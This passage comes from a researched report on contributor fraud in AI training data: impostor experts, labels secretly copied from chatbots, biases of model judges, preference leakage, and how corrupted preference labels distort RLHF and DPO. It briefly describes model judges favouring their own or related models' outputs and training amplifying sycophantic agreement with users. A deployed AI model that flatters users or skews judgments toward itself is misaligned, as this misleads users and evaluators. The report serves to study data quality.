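The same article describes a different fraud. Former employees said that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said it recovered the money and customers lost nothing. The allegation is about payments and doesn't show that either relative supplied a bad label. Checks for stolen credentials wouldn't catch this fraud, because both men could have passed an identity check with their own documents even if they weren't experts.

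## Evidence on false claims of expertise

A contributor can pass an identity check without having the expertise they claim. No published study appears to measure how often contributors lie to data vendors about their degrees or professions. The closest evidence comes from paid surveys and experiments, where people also gain by claiming a characteristic they lack.

### Lying to qualify for a paid study

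*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four Mechanical Turk studies in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some lied when the study stated its requirements. Others lied after working out the requirements from having been turned away from the same study or having taken similar ones. *Do imposters threaten data quality?* (Drummey and Kan, 2018) also found a lot of misrepresentation on Mechanical Turk when the requirements were explicit.

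Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, reported the same behaviour and recommended that researchers first ask workers about themselves in a separate survey that gives no hint of what will matter, then invite only those who qualify. This removes the reason to lie, at least until workers learn which answers lead to more work. Data vendors often do the opposite, advertising for a lawyer or a physicist and stating the hourly rate.

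Researchers usually can't check an individual's answer, so *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) compared groups instead. The study invited members of a nationally representative American panel to take a one-minute survey about vaccines, and 2,275 people responded. Some learned that they qualified for payment only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. A control group qualified if they had ever received any vaccine, so they had nothing to gain by lying about flu vaccination.

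In the control group, 52.2% of people reported a recent flu vaccine. About 63% did when payment required having had one, and between 42% and 47% did when payment required not having had one. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues compared each group with the control group and estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people had lied.

The two paid conditions also give an estimate without the control group. Suppose a share p of people are truly vaccinated, and a share d of ineligible people lie in either condition. Then:

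- Where payment requires the vaccine, the share reporting it is p + d(1 − p).
- Where payment requires not having had it, the share reporting it is p − dp.

The difference is d, whatever the true vaccination rate. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues found differences of 16.6, 21.0 and 15.4 percentage points at the three levels of pay, so about 18% of ineligible people apparently lied. The 95% intervals run from roughly 8 to 29 points, so the estimate is imprecise. The comparison separates lying from carelessness, because someone who says yes to everything would say yes in both conditions. But the 18% may also include people who weren't sure whether their vaccination fell within the six months and guessed the convenient answer. People can stretch the truth about expertise in a similar way, for example when someone who once took a statistics course calls himself a statistician.

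Raising the payment from $5 to $20 didn't increase the rate of lying. This is some evidence against assuming that expert rates attract proportionally more liars, though a one-off payment of $20 is a weak test of what people would do for months of work at $100 an hour. The lie was also easier to keep up, because claiming a flu vaccine takes one click and a false expert has to maintain the pretence through every task.

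Participants' later answers did little to show who had lied. Those who claimed to qualify rated three statements about childhood vaccines, and their average scores didn't differ significantly from those of control participants who reported the same vaccination status. Only about one in six of the people who claimed a recent vaccine under the incentive were probably lying, too few to change the average much.

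The panel's members seem honest when they have less to gain. In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, only 0.5% of respondents from the same panel, by then run by the research company Ipsos, claimed to have a health condition the researchers had invented, compared with 14.4% on Mechanical Turk. But roughly 18% of ineligible people on this panel lied when payment depended on the answer, so the low figure doesn't show that a workforce will be honest about its qualifications.

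### Why rare qualifications attract impostors

When few applicants have a required qualification, even a low rate of lying can leave a project with more impostors than experts. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 1% of them have the qualification, and 5% of the others falsely claim it. A project that admits everyone who claims the qualification would admit 10 genuine experts and about 50 impostors, so only about 17% of those admitted would be genuine.

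The general formula, where q is the share who qualify and d is the share of the rest who lie, is:

share of those admitted who are genuine = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

| Share of applicants who qualify | 1% of the rest lie | 5% lie | 18% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 38% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |

Over much of this range, the share of applicants who qualify matters more than the share who lie. A vendor that approaches people with suitable job histories might start near the top row. One that advertises on social media and lets anyone apply could be much further down, especially if the client wants a rare combination, such as a liver specialist who speaks Swahili. Gordon, Fujinaga‐Gordon and Sherwin (2024) make the same argument about surveys of small populations in *Fraudulent Online Survey Respondents May Disproportionately Threaten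 Validity of Research*. They believed an "extreme preponderance" of responses to their own survey were fraudulent.

When a survey asks about a qualification or experience that almost nobody has, nearly all the people who claim it are answering falsely. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 survey in which 12% of respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a larger Pew survey of 11,114 people from November 2024, in which 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. A researcher who used that question to recruit astronauts would have had about 1,100 participants, probably none of whom were astronauts.

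These percentages shouldn't be used directly in the table as rates of lying about expertise. Neither question restricted who could take the survey, and many of the people who said yes were probably saying yes to almost everything, perhaps because they had learned that a yes often leads to paid work. In Mercer's sample, 7% said yes to at least ten of fifteen other questions, many of which would apply to few people. Such people would be easier to catch than a contributor who reads the advert and claims exactly the degree it asks for.

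### What an expert adds to a label

A false credential affects the data only if genuine experts would have given different answers. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with non-experts on difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field and skilled people from other fields answered them. The people from other fields could search the web but not use a chatbot.

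The specialists, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-specialists were right 34% of the time, even though they had web access and spent over half an hour on the average question. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Web access and general ability therefore did little to make up for the lack of specialist knowledge.

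The gap partly results from how the questions were chosen. Writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and when non-specialists failed, so *GPQA* shows how large the gap can be, and it may be smaller on a typical task. But developers pay for experts mainly to do tasks like those in *GPQA*. If the 10 genuine experts and 50 impostors from the earlier example answered such questions as accurately as the specialists and non-specialists in *GPQA*, their average accuracy would be about 39%.

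The specialists themselves scored 65%, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a contributor lied about a degree. Experts can also write wrong answer keys, as audits of benchmarks have found.

Expertise appears to matter less for broad preference ratings. In Jha's comparison, replacing screened experts with crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by only about 1.9 percentage points. If 30% of the expert group had secretly been ordinary crowdworkers, the win rate would typically have shifted by about 0.6 points. The difference could be much larger on a dataset of questions like those in *GPQA*.

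### A false expert with a chatbot

*GPQA* barred chatbots, which would have helped the non-specialists only modestly at the time, since GPT-4 scored 39%. Developers have since reported scores above 90% on a carefully checked subset of the questions. A false expert who pastes in a current model's answers could therefore outscore an honest specialist on this test. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the questions are published and could have been in the training data, but it is no longer safe to assume that an impostor's work will be poor enough to expose them.

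An impostor without a chatbot tends to leave visible signs, such as misused terms, thin explanations or failure to answer at all. Work done with a chatbot reads well, and the results of non-specialists in *GPQA* show how hard it can be for a reviewer from another field to find a mistake, even with half an hour and a web browser.

Copied errors matter most when a developer hires experts to find its model's mistakes, because a pasted answer can repeat those mistakes.

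Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and a rater marks each one as right or wrong. These invented figures compare four raters:

| Rater | Wrong answers caught, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 | Judgments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine expert, right on 80% of answers | 80 | 180 | 80% |
| False expert who guesses | 50 | 450 | 50% |
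| False expert who asks the same model | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| False expert who asks a different model | 50 | 50 | 90% |

The third row assumes that the model judges its original answers to be correct. The contributor in that row ties with the user of a different model for the most accurate judgments, but tells the developer nothing about its model's mistakes. A check based on average accuracy would rank this contributor above the genuine expert.

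The fourth row assumes that the other model is also right 90% of the time and shares half of the first model's mistakes. Its judgments are useful, and arguably more useful than the expert's because it rejects far fewer right answers. But it misses all 50 mistakes that the two models share, while the genuine expert would catch about 40 of them if the expert's errors are unrelated to the models'. The developer could also have asked the second model directly for far less than an expert's fee.

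Genuine experts may also rely on chatbots, but a physicist who checks a chatbot's derivation can notice errors that an impostor would usually miss.

### How vendors check claims

Vendors combine several checks on applicants. Mercor's applicants take a video interview in which an AI asks about their experience and field. Vendors also commonly test subject knowledge and ask for identity documents, CVs or proof of a degree. However, a former Remotasks queue manager said nobody verified the degrees that clients required.

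No vendor appears to have published how often its vetting admits unqualified people or rejects qualified ones. Readers can't infer either rate from a vendor's statement that it interviews everyone or rejects most applicants. A vendor that rejects 95% of applicants could still admit mostly impostors if few enough applicants are experts and the impostors are good at interviews.

Each check also tests something slightly different from expertise at the time of the work. A degree certificate or an entry in a public register of lawyers shows that a qualified person exists, but the applicant may have borrowed that person's identity. In an interview, a stand-in may take the applicant's place, or the applicant could read a chatbot's answers from a second screen. Skill tests have the same weaknesses if applicants take them unsupervised.

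Mercer's survey offers a rough comparison for document checks, although it involved ordinary respondents. It tested the effect of keeping only people whose name and address matched a commercial database of American voters. Just under half of the respondents agreed to give those details, and 73% of these matched, which left 36% of the original sample. Yet after this filtering, the share who said yes to at least ten of the fifteen questions rose from 7% to 12%.

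The voter match had two problems. People who refused to give their details seemed more honest than those who agreed. Of those who refused, 3% gave ten or more yes answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details accurate enough to match, possibly someone else's. A degree check should work better because it is stricter and tests the qualification directly. But asking for sensitive documents could similarly put off honest specialists while doing little to stop someone who has bought a false identity.

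Other checks in Mercer's study worked better. Removing everyone who claimed one of four practically impossible things, such as the visit to the space station, cut the share of respondents who gave ten or more yes answers to 1%. An automated screening service cut it to 2%, though nearly half of the sample failed at least one of its tests. A data vendor could ask applicants about a professional certificate that doesn't exist. That question should catch people who claim everything, but probably not someone with a convincing story about one degree.

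Adding a second check helps only if it rejects impostors who passed the first. If an interview passes 90% of the 10 genuine experts and 10% of the 50 impostors in the earlier example, it admits 9 experts and 5 impostors, so 64% of those admitted are genuine. Adding a skill test with the same error rates would raise this share to 94% if impostors who passed the interview were no more likely than other impostors to pass the test. If the same five impostors use a chatbot to pass both, the share falls to 62%, because the test removes about one more expert and no impostors.

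## Experiments on evaluation scores when labels are AI-assisted

A model's test score can rise without any change in the model if the people who write the answer key have seen its answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 Prolific workers, more than 7,000 annotations and preregistered hypotheses.

### What happened when workers saw a model's suggestions

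The workers read excerpts from recorded community discussions and marked which themes applied to each one. Two hundred excerpts came from New York discussions of Covid-19 and vaccination, with a list of 20 themes such as the influence of family and friends. Another 200 came from Boston discussions of local problems before an election, with a list of 41 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

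A control group worked without help. The other workers saw themes that GPT-4 had picked, in one of three formats: a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or the suggested boxes already highlighted. The team tried all three formats on the New York excerpts. It then repeated the plain-text version twice, once with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and once with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts.

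Workers mostly accepted GPT-4's suggestions when they saw them. On the New York excerpts, the unassisted majority had chosen only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. Majorities who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format, so a note about AI did little to discourage workers from accepting them. The share of suggestions that all five workers chose rose from 8% without help to 38% when the boxes were already highlighted.

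Workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed hidden comprehension checks about as often as the control group. The suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. Workers spent 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate how useful the suggestions were.

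The team then scored the two models against each set of human labels, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the key confirms, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model applies a theme to 20 excerpts and the key confirms 10 of them, its precision is 50%. If the key applies the theme to 25 excerpts in all, the model's recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.44. A perfect match scores 1. The averages across the New York themes were:

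| Labels treated as correct | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted crowd | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions | 0.79 | – |
| Crowd that saw Llama's suggestions | – | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's own labels | 1 by definition | 0.62 |

Only the answer key changed, while the models' answers stayed the same. The largest rise was on a theme about health education by community organisations, where GPT-4's score went from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score stayed at 0.81 on the theme where it already matched the unassisted crowd best.

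The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which the whole key comes from GPT-4. A gap of 0.03 between the two models becomes a gap of 0.38. Llama's score also rises, because its labels resemble GPT-4's more than they resemble the crowd's. (The F1 scores that the paper lists theme by theme for this comparison average only 0.44, but the precision and recall listed beside them give 0.62, so the list is probably a printing error.)

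Some of the rise may reflect better labels. Workers choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and unassisted workers on this task agreed with each other only weakly or moderately. Suggestions may have corrected some oversights, which would make the higher score closer to the truth. The comparison had no expert labels to distinguish these corrections from cases where workers simply deferred to the suggestion, so it shows how much the score depends on the answer key but not which key was better.

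### How secret copying would differ

The workers in this experiment broke no rules, so it resembles fraud only by analogy. Someone who secretly pastes in a chatbot's labels would probably follow them more closely than these workers, who read each excerpt and rejected some suggestions. But everyone in an assisted group saw the same suggestions, which came from the model that the team then scored. On a real project, only some contributors would copy, and they might use several chatbots, none of which the developer is testing.

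At the copying rates found on Prolific, that second difference probably matters more. If assisted crowds had labelled 9% of the excerpts and unassisted crowds the rest, GPT-4's average F1 would have risen by roughly 0.03 instead of 0.32. A rise of 0.03 is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Llama, but far too small to make a poor model look good. If assisted crowds had labelled 33% of the excerpts, the rise would have been about 0.1. Both estimates assume that annotators copied only from the model being tested.

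### When a chatbot picks the better answer

If a rater secretly asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, a model's judgment is recorded as a person's. Developers also use models as judges openly, so there is a good deal of research on the models' biases.

The best-known concern is that a model favours its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and then compare summaries in pairs without being told who wrote them. When two models judged the same pairs, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries added up to more than one, so at least one model overrated its own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Among versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 fine-tuned to recognise their own writing, those that recognised it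 better also favoured it more.

Later work suggests that much of this apparent favouritism is ordinary error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with an added control. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer when it was the worse of two, and how often it chose a similarly poor answer from another model in its place. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will often choose a bad one whoever wrote it, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, that difference made up 10.4% of the bias that the original methods had measured.

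The result for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 disappeared. Both were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, and it comes from the same company as the two judges, so the test is worth repeating with human verdicts. Some larger models still favoured their own output. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers to maths problems 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers, though on only 20 problems.

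A secretly used chatbot's votes narrow the gaps between all the models in a ranking if it can't tell good answers from bad ones, but push one model upwards if it favours its own answers.

A chatbot can also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge was shown its own answers. The study compared the support each family's answers received from a judge in the same family with the support the same answers received from the other three judges. Because the answers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. The bias remained when the study took account of blind human verdicts on a sample of the answers.

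Simply comparing how much each judge supported its own model family with how much it supported the others would have been misleading. This comparison gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

The 6.7-point average gives a rough idea of how much raters' secret use of chatbots could shift human ratings. If 9% of raters copied the verdicts of a chatbot from the same family as one of the contestants, that contestant's win rate would rise by about 0.6 points. If 33% did, it would rise by about 2.2 points, slightly more than the shift Jha found between crowdworkers and experts. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated leaderboard. About 16% of raters would have to copy to close such a gap. These estimates assume that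 honest people would judge the answers much as unrelated models do, and that all the copiers use chatbots from one family. If they used several families, the gains would partly cancel out.

Most of the models in these two 2026 papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. Tests for *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as graders, showed no strong tendency for graders to be lenient towards models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models that judged medical answers ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. No physicians rated those answers, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

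A contributor who secretly uses a chatbot is also likely to ask it only once about each pair. Researchers often ask a model judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, because the order can decide the verdict. In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. In the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of pairs, and the two weaker models did so in more than half. If the platform shuffles the answers, the effect on pairs where the order decides the verdict is similar to random clicking. If it always shows the same model's answer first, that model could gain or lose votes because of its position.

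Chatbots also apply some criteria differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with actual response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters' ratings. Using several chatbots wouldn't remove a bias they share.

Annotators' secret use of AI can also distort the checks that developers run on automated judges. Awuni and colleagues' panel of models gave the same verdict as human annotators on 57.1% of the items where the annotators agreed with each other. If the annotators had copied 20% of their verdicts from the panel, that figure would have risen to about 66%, making the panel look like a better substitute for people than it was.

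### When training data and judges share a source

The same chatbot can influence a project twice if contributors use it to write training examples and raters later use it to score the trained model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a version of this in which the AI use was not hidden. They trained small models on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 gave to 30,000 prompts, then had the same three models judge the results.

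For each pair of trained models, the leakage score measures how much each judge favours the model trained on its own answers. It is the amount by which that model's win rate under that judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of the average. If each judge gives the model trained on its answers 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that model 38%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 24%.

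With small models based on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a leakage score of 23.6%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so the bias isn't universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the team also varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training answers:

| Relationship between the judge and the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
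| Source was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably recognise answers from models trained on the judges' own output. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three trained models had written an answer 82% of the time, so the training had left a detectable style. In a further test, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

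Li and colleagues found that leakage increased in proportion to the share of training answers that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. At that rate, if contributors had copied 9% of the training answers from the chatbot that later judged the model, the leakage score would be about 2%, which would give the trained model about one extra percentage point of wins in an otherwise even contest.

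Copied preference labels appear to have a weaker effect than copied answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 only chose between pairs of answers for the training data, the leakage score was 5.2%. This is a single comparison on two benchmarks, but the difference makes sense because a full answer contains much more of a chatbot's style than a choice between two answers does. Experiments that deliberately corrupt preference labels have measured the effect on trained models more directly.

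### Could secret AI use improve the data?

Chatbots often label text better than crowd workers do, so some fraud might leave the buyer with better data. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers who had good records. Both got the same instructions for classifying tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's position on a law. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes several other studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers, and current models are much stronger.

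Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants, on texts where two assistants had given the same label. The evidence that ChatGPT labels well therefore depends on labels that people produced without it. Results also vary between tasks. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) quotes a passage describing model performance as "highly contingent on both the data set and the type of annotation task". Whether secret AI use helps also depends on what the buyer wants the labels for.

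The argument is most convincing for factual labels in training data. Suppose workers are right 55% of the time on two-choice questions and a chatbot is right 80% of the time. A majority of five independent workers would be right only 59% of the time, so the labels would be better if everyone copied the chatbot. If the workers were as accurate as the chatbot, copying would make the labels worse, as it did in the earlier majority-vote example. Even where copying helps, the buyer pays human rates for chatbot labels, which cost Gilardi and colleagues less than a third of a cent each.

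Subjective labels are supposed to record what people think, so a plausible label from a chatbot is still the wrong kind of data. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels would stand out. The researchers used film ratings from the website MovieLens and crowd workers' verdicts on whether political statements about Covid-19 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured the change in the group's agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also replaced a person with random labels.

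| Task | People only | GPT-4o mini replaces one person | Random labels replace one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Truth of statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The team counted GPT-4o mini as equivalent to a person if the change was smaller than a margin based on the difference between two groups of people. It passed on the film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on the political statements (p = 0.155). A low p-value in this kind of test is evidence of equivalence, so the second result means only that the test didn't establish equivalence, not that the model differed from people. Average agreement barely changed.

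People agreed so little about the political statements that even random labels made hardly any difference. The test also replaced only one of 19 people for the films and one of 43 for the statements, which makes any substitute hard to notice. On subjective tasks like these, a buyer who monitors agreement is unlikely to spot one contributor who copies from a chatbot.

The labels can still misrepresent people's opinions. GPT-4o mini rated the films from a list of titles and was told to act as an average viewer, so its ratings resembled people's without recording anyone's enjoyment of a film. It mostly chose the middle of the scale for the political statements, while people were more willing to say true or false. In the New York experiment, the unassisted crowd found only four excerpts in which someone cited data as a reason for a vaccination decision. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions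 found 19, enough to change a researcher's account of what motivated the community.

A more accurate chatbot does more harm to human baselines, because it raises the score credited to people. If Gilardi and colleagues' crowd workers had secretly used ChatGPT at the 84% rate that Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, ChatGPT's measured advantage over people would have shrunk from 25 points to 4.

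Copying answers from a model can also ruin an answer key used to score related models, even when most of the answers are correct, as in the earlier example where a copied key put two models in the wrong order. The same could happen to a developer comparing a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the old model is right on 90% of questions, and the new one gives the same answers except that it corrects half of the old one's mistakes. If contributors copied the whole key from the old model, the key would be 90% accurate, perhaps more accurate than one they wrote themselves. But the old model would score 100% and the new one 95%, because the new one would lose a mark for every mistake it corrected.

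## Experiments on RLHF with corrupted preference labels

Contributors can corrupt preference labels by clicking at random, copying a chatbot's choices or deliberately picking the worse answer. Researchers have run many experiments on random errors and deliberate attacks, but they have studied chatbot-generated labels mainly where the developer openly asked for them. The damage depends on how many labels are false and whether the false ones favour the same kind of answer.

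### Random errors and a consistent bias

Suppose a share P of honest raters prefers response A to response B, and random errors reverse a share e of all the labels. A keeps P(1 − e) of the labels and gains (1 − P)e that should have gone to B:

recorded share for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 80% and e is 20%, the recorded share is 68%. In a reward model that fits these shares exactly, the score gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.75, but A would still score higher. As in the earlier saboteur example, a random click does half the damage of a reversal, so 40% random clicks would have the same effect.

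Now suppose that 20% of the labels always favour the longer answer. If honest raters prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, its recorded share is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52%, and the reward model learns the wrong preference. When a share b of labels always favours the longer answer, the winner changes wherever honest support for that answer lies between (0.5 − b)/(1 − b) and 50%:

| Labels that always favour the longer answer | Honest support at which the winner changes |
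|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% to 50% |
| 9% | 45.1% to 50% |
| 20% | 37.5% to 50% |
| 33% | 25.4% to 50% |

Training can then enlarge a small bias, depending on β, the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model begins equally likely to give either of two answers, full optimisation makes the odds between them exp(gap/β). With β at 0.1, the random errors above hardly matter, because the model gives answer A more than 99.9% of the time with or without them. The biased labels, however, raise the probability of the longer answer from 2% under honest labels to 69%. These figures show why bias is more dangerous than random errors, though they exaggerate the effect because real training usually stops short of full optimisation.

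*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives an example in which raters' condition shifts a preference from 50% to 53%, which in an idealised calculation would move the trained model from 50% to 77%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training amplifies flattery in this way. Training makes a model agree with users more if the agreeable answers it would already give earn a higher average reward than its other answers. The source of the extra reward doesn't matter, so labels copied from a flattering chatbot could have the same effect as labels from honest raters who enjoy flattery.

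Honest labels tend to favor longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model told to prefer the longer answer matched about 57% of human labels in two datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A contributor who always picks the longer answer would therefore look slightly more reliable than one who clicks at random, but would do more harm.

### Random errors in reward models

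*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on them. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. As expected from the arithmetic, their predictions drifted towards 50% instead of reversing.

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. The worst result came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. If that model scored 70% before the corruption, keeping 79% of its accuracy would leave it at 55%.

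Accuracy also doesn't show how much wrong labels shrink the gap between a model's scores for better and worse answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, reversing up to half of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 33% were wrong for the larger one.

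Wu then had the corrupted smaller models choose among up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and used an uncorrupted reward model to evaluate the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the answers were improving.

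The random errors also shifted the reward model's scores in favor of longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong. The model apparently relied more on length, which is easy to detect, because the labels gave a weaker signal about quality. The simple formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each comparison separately.

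*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing lazy clicking, because it replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with clean labels. It fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, 72.2% when three quarters were, and 53.2% when all were. Accuracy fell least on safety and more on hard chat questions and reasoning. If a tenth of a workforce clicked at random, average accuracy would therefore fall only slightly, though accuracy on difficult material could fall more.

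More data can make up for some of the noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the usual relationship between training and reward still held when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. Extra comparisons help only if the errors don't consistently favor the same kind of response.

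All of these experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. If random errors had already reversed 20% of the original labels, reversing a random 20% of the full set would bring the total to 32%, since some reversals would correct existing errors. The percentages therefore measure added corruption, not the total a model can withstand.

### Random errors without a separate reward model

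Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative to the original RLHF method. It trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises:

−log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A reversed label pushes the model in training directly towards the worse answer, but honest labels on similar pairs push it towards the better one.

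For *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations. They used a larger model's preferences as the correct labels, so they could control exactly how many labels were wrong. They then measured how often the larger model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

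When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the model it started from, but at 50% it did worse. These results are from a small, old model, but they suggest that fraud does the most harm in a dataset that already has almost as many wrong labels as training can tolerate.

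Gao and colleagues also found that errors that fell more often on close calls did about as much harm as evenly spread ones. With reward models, however, Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. The results may differ because Wu reversed every close pair, leaving no honest labels on similar pairs to correct the errors. If lazy contributors give up mainly on hard comparisons, an average noise rate could understate the damage there.

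Wrong answers in a training answer key seem to do more harm than wrong preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when its final answer matches the key, for example on a maths problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as more of the key was wrong, with no safe level, and that even 20% to 30% noise measurably lowered accuracy. At 50%, several improved training algorithms still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the ordinary algorithm with a clean key. Noise probably does more harm here because each problem has its own answer, so correct answers to other problems do little to offset a wrong one. Contributors who write maths problems may therefore do more damage by pasting wrong answers than raters do by clicking carelessly.

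### Labels copied from a model

Labels copied from one chatbot mostly fall on the same side of a comparison, so they act like the bias towards longer answers. If they make up 9% of all labels, they can overturn an honest majority only when it is smaller than 55%. At 33%, they can overturn majorities of up to about 75%. Where the chatbot agrees with most people, copying strengthens the right preference.

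No published experiment appears to mix realistic, undisclosed AI-assisted labels into human preference data and then train a model on that data. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) created similar data by replacing 10% of the labellers in a preference dataset with simulated cheaters who submitted a language model's labels, and another 10% with simulated cheaters who used other lazy strategies. But its purpose was to detect the cheaters, so it doesn't show how their labels would affect a model trained on them.

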